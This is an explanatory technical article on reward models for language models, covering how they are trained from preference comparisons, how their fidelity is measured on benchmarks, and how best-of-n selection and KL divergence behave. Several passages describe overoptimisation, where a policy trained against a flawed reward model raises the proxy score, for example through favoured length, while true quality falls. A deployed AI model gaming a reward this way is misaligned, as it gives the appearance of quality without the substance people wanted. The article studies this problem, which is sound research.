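# Reward models as stand-ins for human preferences: what a better reward model changes in training, best-of-n selection and evaluation

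## What a reward model is and the three ways it is used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a possible output and returns a score. Its developers train it on human judgements about which of two outputs is better, so that the output people would choose tends to get the higher score. Many things people want from a language model, such as a clear summary or a helpful reply, are easy to recognise but hard to define with a rule. Asking a person to judge every output would cost too much, but a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score any output automatically.

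Developers use the scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring outputs, to pick the best of several outputs a model has already produced, and to grade or rank finished systems. In each case the reward model is an imperfect substitute for people's judgment.

### Origins and present use

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind learning a score from comparisons in 1952, and engineers later used related methods to rank search results. The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip with the better behaviour. A reward model learned to score behaviour from those choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained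 the robot or game player to earn a higher score. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts was enough for most of the tasks. A backflip, which had no hand-written reward, took about an hour of feedback.

Researchers at OpenAI developed the method for text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those the posters had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) built a system that answers questions by browsing the web, and used reward models in all three ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved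 from single tasks to general instructions. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning against its score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In 2026 developers use learned reward models alongside other kinds of reward. Where a program can check the result, as with a maths answer or code that has tests, they can reward the model for passing the check. They use learned reward models for open-ended tasks that no program can check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe that combines these rewards. The maths and coding stages use verifiable rewards, a language model with a rubric scores instruction following, and the final stage uses a learned reward model for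 the general quality of replies. The team put the learned reward model last because its score is especially easy to game. The final stage raised the system's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. The reward model could not reliably assess complex instructions or tasks that involve using tools, so the team left those prompts out. This is one company's recipe, and most developers publish less about theirs.

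### Collecting preferences

A reward model is trained on pairs of outputs, each with a label for the better one. For every Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from the language model in training, its earlier version, the post's author and several baseline systems. Labellers saw two summaries at a time and chose the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

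Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by asking labellers to rank between four and nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each task yields 6 to 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Training on all the pairs from a prompt in one step prevented this. Nakano and colleagues let labellers call a tie, and counted it as a 50% preference for each output.

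Researchers deliberately asked people for comparisons instead of marks out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer. Some labels now come from language models instead of people. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o.

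People often disagree about which output is better, so no reward model can match all of their labels. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on 73% of pairs.

### From scores to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two outputs, and r(x, y) for the score. The probability that a person prefers y₁ is

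$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Elo ratings in chess work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which the labeller preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

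$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the training algorithm lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.3 and answer B a score of 1.3. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training corrects the gap nearly three times as strongly. With a gap of 3, the model would predict that people choose A 95% of the time, and with equal scores it would predict 50%.

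The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. Training also never compares outputs for different prompts, so little keeps scores comparable across prompts. When Chang and colleagues ran a single reward model over several preference datasets, the outputs that people had preferred averaged −4.2 in one dataset, while even the rejected outputs averaged 12.1 in another. Whether a score of 12 indicates a good answer therefore depends on how other answers to the same prompt would score.

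The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is very large, whereas real labellers err at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps any predicted preference below 95%.

### Scalar models, generative models and prompted judges

The equations above describe a scalar reward model. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of a language model, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that outputs a single number.

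A generative reward model keeps the text-producing layer and states its preference in words, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare or rate outputs, and it needs no preference training specifically for this task. Malik and colleagues tested text-producing models with two kinds of instruction, one asking for the best of four outputs and the other for a rating of each output alone. They reported the results of whichever worked better for each model.

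Neither design scored highest on all of their tests, most of which involve picking the one correct output from four. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average, 84.1, while Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, averaged 79.5. Gemini led on the maths questions, 89.8 to 77.6. Both models date from 2025, and general-purpose models have improved a good deal since.

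### Proxy reward and gold reward

Every reward model gives only a proxy for what people prefer. The proxy reward is the reward model's score that someone is optimising or selecting by. Stiennon and colleagues said their reward model was imperfect because it had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries.

The resulting errors can be systematic. In one of their tests, their larger reward model showed a bias towards longer summaries that people did not share. Labellers made small edits to improve a summary. When the improved version was also shorter, other people chose it 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

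Even a reward model that fit its training data perfectly would reproduce the judgements of particular people. For InstructGPT, these were about 40 contractors following the researchers' instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices were not in the training data, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. The drop is small, but the new labellers came from the same pool of contractors. A prompted judge doesn't need these labels, but its verdicts depend on its earlier training and on the wording of the instructions. Lambert and Calandra point out in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the reward model, the language model it trains and the final evaluation are three separate parts, and that progress in one need not carry over to the others.

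Measuring the damage from a flawed proxy takes many human judgements. To avoid that expense, experimenters often choose a large reward model and treat its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labels pairs of outputs, and the experimenters train smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimise against a proxy while recording both scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, proxies with 3 million to 3 billion, and 100,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It sampled 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Such experiments can reveal overoptimisation, the range in which the proxy reward still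 rises while the gold reward falls.

This design measures exactly how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labeled its data, but not how far the gold model departs from people. The labels are also cleaner than human ones, since the gold model of Gao and colleagues always marked the output it scored higher as preferred. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiments with random noise in the labels and found the same overall pattern. Random noise is still an easier test than a bias shared by human labelers, so the general pattern of such results is probably more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

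### KL divergence

Both training and selection change which outputs a user is likely to see, and researchers need a measure of how large the change is. They call the language model that produces the outputs the policy, and its version before optimisation the reference policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

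Here π(y|x) is the probability that the new policy produces output y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference policy. Their ratio, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), is how many times more probable the output has become, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over outputs from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

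Aouad and colleagues set a limit on divergence from the reference and look for the policy with the highest proxy reward within that limit. Divergence is most useful for comparing runs of the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges much more from the reference than best-of-n selection does for a similar gain, and they advise against using divergence to compare the two methods.

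### The three uses

Policy optimisation starts with a policy, a reward model and a set of prompts, which need no labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. The usual aim is to maximise the average proxy reward minus a penalty, λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The resulting policy can run without the reward model.

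Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is a form of reranking, which means ordering a list of candidates by score. It takes more compute per request because the policy generates n outputs instead of one. People preferred the largest WebGPT model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary single answers 68% of the time. Compared with the same single answers, they preferred those of a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model 58% of the time. Some developers also use the selected outputs as training data.

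In evaluation, a reward model or prompted judge scores the outputs of finished systems on a common set of prompts, or compares the outputs in pairs. Researchers call either one a judge in this role. Averaging over the prompts gives each system an overall result, which researchers use to rank the systems or make a decision. Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose which version of a model to keep. Nakano and colleagues trained a separate "validation" reward model on comparisons set aside for it, to save the cost of human evaluation in their scaling experiments. They found that it predicted human preference well, but claimed this only for systems that had not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

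The same errors do different harm in each use. Evaluation averages many scores, best-of-n selection keeps only the highest of n, and policy optimisation changes the outputs that the reward model scores. Suppose sixteen equally good outputs are scored, each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The average of the sixteen scores will typically be off by a quarter of a point. The highest score will on average be about 1.8 points too high, even though that output is no better than the others. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, so a reward model that overrates long outputs will still favour the wordier system however many prompts are used.

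A reward model's errors can compound during policy optimisation, because training makes any habit it overrates more common in the next batch of outputs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs during training, so its accuracy on other models' outputs may be a poor guide to how well it will train the policy. They also prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Nearly equal scores are not a problem for best-of-n selection, which only picks the output with the highest score.

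## Measuring how closely a reward model follows preferences

The fidelity of a reward model is how closely its scores follow the preferences it stands for. Researchers measure it by comparing the scores with human choices, answers that a program can check, or gold reward. They use several measures because each one misses some kinds of error, and two reward models that are equal on one measure can be far apart on another.

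### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward model orders as the labels do. For N labelled pairs,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{w}) > r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big],$$

where y^w is the preferred output, y^l is the rejected one, and the term in the sum is 1 if the preferred output has the higher score and 0 otherwise. The formula ignores the size of the gap, so a near miss costs as much as a gross error. The result also depends on the choice of pairs. A reward model that easily tells a good answer from nonsense may do little better than chance on two good answers.

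Guessing between two answers matches human preferences about 50% of the time, but a crude rule can do better. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues compared reward models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous language models. On difficult prompts, a baseline that judges answers by their length matched 59.8% of the votes, while the best judge, a combination of several language models, matched 68.6%.

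### Picking one answer of several

A harder test than comparing two answers offers one good answer and several worse ones, and counts a success only if the good answer gets the highest score. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on the same prompts. GPT-4o ordered 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but found the best answer in only 63.9% of the lists. On prompts that asked for something harmful, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9% on lists.

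Accuracy inevitably drops when a reward model has to rank the good answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks it above each wrong answer 80% of the time would rank it above all three 0.8³, or 51%, of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure is usually somewhat higher because the comparisons share the same good answer. This measure ignores how bad the chosen answer is when the reward model picks a wrong one.

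### Rank correlation

Rank correlation compares the reward model's ordering of a whole list with the correct ordering. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With no ties, τ = 2A − 1, so an accuracy of 80% is a τ of 0.6. Spearman's ρ uses the distance dᵢ between each item's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Squaring the distances heavily penalizes even one badly misplaced item. Both measures run from −1 to 1 and ignore how far apart the scores are.

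A reward model can rank language models much as people do even if it often disagrees with individual votes. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models in their data, and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of individual votes on difficult prompts, fewer than the length baseline did, but its ranking of the language models correlated with the human ranking at ρ = 0.95, compared with 0.34 for the length baseline. This is probably because averaging removes scattered errors but not a consistent bias.

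Ordinary correlation, which compares the scores themselves, can mislead when it pools answers to different prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its ratings with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, which is the relevant figure for choosing between those answers. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's ratings, and even more of the variation in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts, so agreement about answers to the same prompt accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

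### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its score gaps match what people do: when it predicts 70%, people choose that output 70% of the time. One way to check is to group predictions of similar confidence and average the difference between predicted and actual rates. Another is the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - z_i)^2,$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the first output wins and zᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25.

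Calibration alone does not make a reward model useful. If the order of the two outputs is random, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated and cannot choose between them. Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same, since doubling every score makes every prediction more confident without changing the order. For prompted judges, calibration also depends on how the confidence is obtained. Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.12 when GPT-5 stated a probability in its answer, and 0.27 when the probability came from its next-token predictions.

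### Reward variance

Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over the outputs that a policy π is likely to produce for a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where r̄(x) is the average score for that prompt. It matters mainly for training, which slows down when the variance is low. It ignores preferences entirely, so a reward model that hands out wildly different scores at random has high variance. It also depends on the units. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so researchers need to put two reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

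### Errors among the top-scored outputs

Selection and training both favour high-scoring outputs, so errors among those outputs matter more than errors among lower-scoring ones. One way to measure errors among the high-scoring outputs is to compute pairwise accuracy on only the k outputs with the highest proxy reward.

In this invented example, three reward models score five answers to one prompt.

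| | Gold reward | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Answer C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Answer D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Answer E | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Kendall's τ | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy among its top three | | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Gold reward of its top choice | | 5 | 3 | 5 |
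| Variance of its scores | | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Each model gets eight of the ten pairs right. P overrates the worst answer, but not by enough to change which answer it ranks first. Q ranks a middling answer first, so selecting with it is no better here than choosing at random. R ranks the answers in the same order as P, so it would select the same one. But its scores have only a tenth of the spread, so the probabilities it gives to the answers it prefers are barely above 50%.

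Landesberg measured the cost of such errors with a quantity called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{gold reward of the chosen answers} - \text{gold reward of random answers}}{\text{gold reward of the best answers} - \text{gold reward of random answers}},$$

with each term averaged over prompts. Random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%. GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time and achieved a recovery of 21.0%. Part of the problem was that it used only about 20 different ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, in a separate test on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Agreement with the reference, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. A low measured fidelity can therefore come from the way researchers collect the scores.

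### Converting correlation into accuracy

Some experiments report the correlation between proxy and gold reward, and others report accuracy. A simple model connects the two. In it, proxy and gold reward are jointly normal over outputs for one prompt, with correlation r. The differences in proxy reward and in gold reward between two random outputs are then also jointly normal, with mean zero and correlation r. The reward model orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign.

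In standard units, the proxy difference equals r times the gold difference plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise. Plot the gold difference against the noise, and the points form a cloud that looks the same from every direction. The two signs disagree in two opposite wedges of this plane, each with an angle of arccos(r), which together hold a share arccos(r)/π of the points. What remains is the accuracy:

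$$A = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives an accuracy of about 67%, 0.8 gives about 80%, and 0.95 gives 90%. Landesberg measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, for which the formula gives 59%. The measured accuracy was 55.2% counting ties as half right and 67.6% excluding ties, so the formula is roughly right even for ratings far from normally distributed.

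The formula applies to random pairs, but top-scored outputs are harder to rank correctly. If two outputs differ in proxy reward by δ standard deviations, the chance that the higher-scoring one is truly better is Φ(rδ/√(2(1 − r²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among sixteen outputs, the best two scores are on average 0.48 standard deviations apart. At r = 0.8, that gap gives an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 80% for random pairs. Real reward models can do worse, because their errors may be larger at the top than elsewhere, which the joint normal model rules out.

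### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs of outputs from the policy that the developers are optimising, and off-policy accuracy on pairs from other models. Off-policy accuracy requires less labelling, because one labelled dataset can serve for every reward model, and most published figures are off-policy.

A reward model's accuracy on outputs from many models can differ widely from its on-policy accuracy, which is measured on outputs from a single policy. Outputs from many models vary more in quality, which makes the better one easier to spot. For example, a reward model whose score is gold reward plus random error might have a correlation of 0.8 with gold reward over a mixed collection of outputs, which gives an accuracy of 80%. If a single policy's outputs vary half as much in quality and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.55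 and accuracy to 69%. A reward model may also have learned to recognise the style of stronger language models, which doesn't help when every output comes from the same model. On-policy accuracy also changes during training, because the policy's outputs change.

Some test sets come closer to the on-policy case. According to *FastGuide* (2026), each pair in JudgeBench contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Such a pair is on-policy only for someone optimising that model.

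### How disagreement among annotators limits accuracy

Suppose a share p of people prefer the more popular of two outputs. A reward model does best by choosing that output, and its choice then matches a randomly chosen person's preference with probability p. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other with probability p² + (1 − p)².

The limit on a reward model's accuracy therefore depends on the agreement rate, a, and on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If people split in the same proportions on every pair, the limit is (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the limit is a. For every other pattern, it falls between these two values. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of pairs, which puts the limit between 73% and 84%. That project's reward model had an accuracy of 72.4%, which may have been close to the limit. These limits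 apply to predicting single votes. The limit is higher for labels that combine several people's votes, and it does not apply where a program can check the answer.

More recent figures show similar disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for a widely used dataset from Anthropic, which puts the limit between 63% and 75%. The paper also analyses repeated judgements in two other datasets. In MultiPref, where several people compare the same two outputs, annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of examples, but their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent on 87.1%. In HelpSteer2, where people rate a single answer from 0 to 4, ratings differed by two points or more on 43.5% of examples for helpfulness and 42.0% for correctness, so people disagree about more than taste.

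### How the main benchmarks are built

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. Its four categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the preferred answer higher. In many items, the rejected answer is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement.

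Scores on RewardBench soon clustered near the maximum. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the 20 leading models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Some of that data also overlapped with the benchmark. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one leading model later removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

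RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers better answers regardless of their style. Each of its 1,327 items has three good answers and three bad ones, written in the same three styles, which range from short to long and heavily formatted. The bad answers typically contain a small but decisive error. Pairing each good answer with each bad one gives nine comparisons per item. A comparison is easy when the good answer has the fancier style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the bad answer has the fancier style. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9% on the easy comparisons but 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

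The RMB benchmark covers 49 kinds of real request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues collected answers from 14 language models. They had GPT-4 list five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then rate each answer from 1 to 5. They paired answers with different ratings but left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more because those were too easy. This produced over 18,000 pairs, and lists with one better answer and at least two worse ones. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A reward model that scores well above those figures may be following GPT-4's preferences more closely than people's.

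Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. The preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, with prompts in more than 121 languages. The correctness part takes 2,555 prompts from tests of maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 sampled answers that a program marked right or wrong, so this part can test how well a reward model selects from a large pool as well as its pairwise accuracy.

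Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are previously unreleased questions that people typed into chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judge it accurate |
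| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | It has the correct result, which the team checked by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It properly complies with or declines a sensitive request |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question, while the others drift off topic |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally valid answers |

A Ties prompt might be a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt on precise instruction following counts about three times as much as one on focus.

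### Current scores

An experimental 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model from 2025, has the highest scores on most of these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | GPT-4o | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly checkable flaws | 86.7 | 97.8 |
| RM-Bench | Decisive errors | 73.1 | 96.0 |
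| RMB | GPT-4 ratings | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| PPE, preference | Human votes | 67.7 | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | Automatic checks | 67.1 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Different checks by domain | 64.9 | 86.5 |

The same model still led the RM-Bench comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). It scored 93.5% on the hard comparisons, so sensitivity to style is no longer a weakness of every reward model.

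Prompted judges have nearly caught up on RewardBench 2. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B a written evaluation procedure, with rubrics and checking tools it could open when needed. This raised its score from 81.1 to 85.0, and to 86.0 when it also had reference material for individual questions. Small differences between top scores mean little, because the limited number of prompts alone gives each average a standard error of about one point. These comparisons also leave out the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

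Scores reported for the same benchmark are not always comparable. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-answer question in RewardBench 2 into three pairs, which raises the chance level from 25% to 50%. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports 81.5% on RewardBench 2 for a judge that combines eight samples, but that score excludes the Ties domain.

An average can also hide opposite strengths. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge with learned rubrics scored 81.9 on precise instruction following and 72.4 on safety, while a Skywork model scored 64.1 and 96.7. On IF-RewardBench, a separate test of instruction following that uses Kendall's τ, Chen and colleagues report 0.52 for their judge and 0.13 for the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B. If there are no ties, these values correspond to ordering about 76% and 57% of pairs correctly.

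General benchmarks leave out some kinds of preference. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 8,576 four-choice questions about ten cultures, each written in the local language. The right answers drew on reference material about the culture in question, and the wrong ones on material about a different culture. General-purpose language models used as judges took the first four places, led by Qwen3-235B at 76.5%. The best scalar reward model came fifth with 73.0%. Both kinds of reward model did well on safety and had the most trouble with questions about values.

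## Best-of-n selection and reranking

Best-of-n selection samples n independent outputs from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward model score. It requires no training beyond that of the reward model. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all or compressing them without changing their order doesn't affect which output is selected.

Generating the outputs takes most of the compute, because a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while a scalar reward model can process a finished output in a single pass. The n outputs can be generated in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait n times as long, but every request still uses the compute for all n. Judges that write out their reasoning use more compute than scalar reward models. A judge that only compares pairs needs n − 1 comparisons for a knockout tournament and n(n − 1)/2 to compare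 every pair. For sixteen outputs, that is 15 or 120 comparisons.

### Reranking in machine translation

Reranking is older than RLHF. In the early 2000s, machine translation researchers had a program list its most probable translations of a sentence, often hundreds, and used a second model to reorder the list. Today the second model is often a quality-estimation model, which predicts how people would rate a translation from the source sentence and the translation alone. Developers train it on human ratings, so it is effectively a reward model. A related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, picks the candidate that is most similar on average to the others.

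The candidates in a reranking list need not be independent samples. A list of the most probable translations tends to contain many that differ by only a word or two, so the reward model has fewer distinct candidates to rank. The formulas below assume independent samples from one policy, so they would overstate the gain from such a list. Researchers also need a separate measure of quality, because choosing translations by a score raises that score whether or not the translations improve.

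### The limit set by a perfect reward model

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, for any policy and any n. Such a model ranks any set of outputs in the same order as the gold reward, so its first choice is the best output in the set. Tiny gaps between its scores slow down policy optimisation, but they don't affect which output is selected here.

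Even a perfect reward model can't select an answer the policy never produced. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, at least one of n samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem the policy solves 1% of the time, this probability is 15% with 16 samples and 47% with 64.

Accuracy is a less reliable guide for choosing between two imperfect reward models, because only mistakes that change which output ranks first affect best-of-n selection.

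### How far selection moves the policy

To measure how much selection changes the distribution of outputs, let u be an output's quantile: the share of the policy's outputs for that prompt that score no higher. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and this is also how many times more probable selection makes an output at quantile u. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives the KL divergence from the reference policy:

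$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers quoted it as exact. The derivation treats quantiles as continuous, in effect assuming that the policy almost never produces the same output twice. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n raises the better output's probability from 1/2 to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than double, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

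The formula is accurate when the n samples rarely include repeats. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. Long replies usually meet this condition, but one-word answers and translations of short sentences may not. When they don't, the error grows roughly as log(nε), where ε is the probability of the top-scoring output. A chart of reward against divergence would then make best-of-n selection look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues offer a closer estimate based on the reference policy's probability for the selected output.

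### Win rate for a given divergence

If the reward model is perfect and there are no ties, the selected output beats a fresh sample from the same policy with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best. The win rate is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked whether any other policy could win more often than best-of-n at the same divergence. The best possible policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is the output's reward quantile and c sets how strongly the policy favours high quantiles. Best-of-n multiplies it by nuⁿ⁻¹ instead. The two policies have almost the same win rate. The difference is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the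 optimal policy about 67.6%, and it shrinks as n grows.

This result is strong but narrow because it assumes that the reward used for selection also decides which answer wins, so it doesn't account for the harm from a flawed proxy. In human comparisons, for example, WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat its single answers only 68% of the time. Flaws in the reward model and disagreement among the human judges both lower that figure. Win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is.

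Best-of-n selection is near-optimal, which is a reason to train a policy to imitate it and avoid generating n samples for every request. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using the best and worst of eight samples for each prompt. Training only on the best samples helped little, while a loss that used both came close to the win rate of real best-of-8 selection. Other training methods had to change the replies much more to reach similar win rates, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The estimated KL divergence barely reflected these changes in length, so users may notice a large difference even when the divergence is low.

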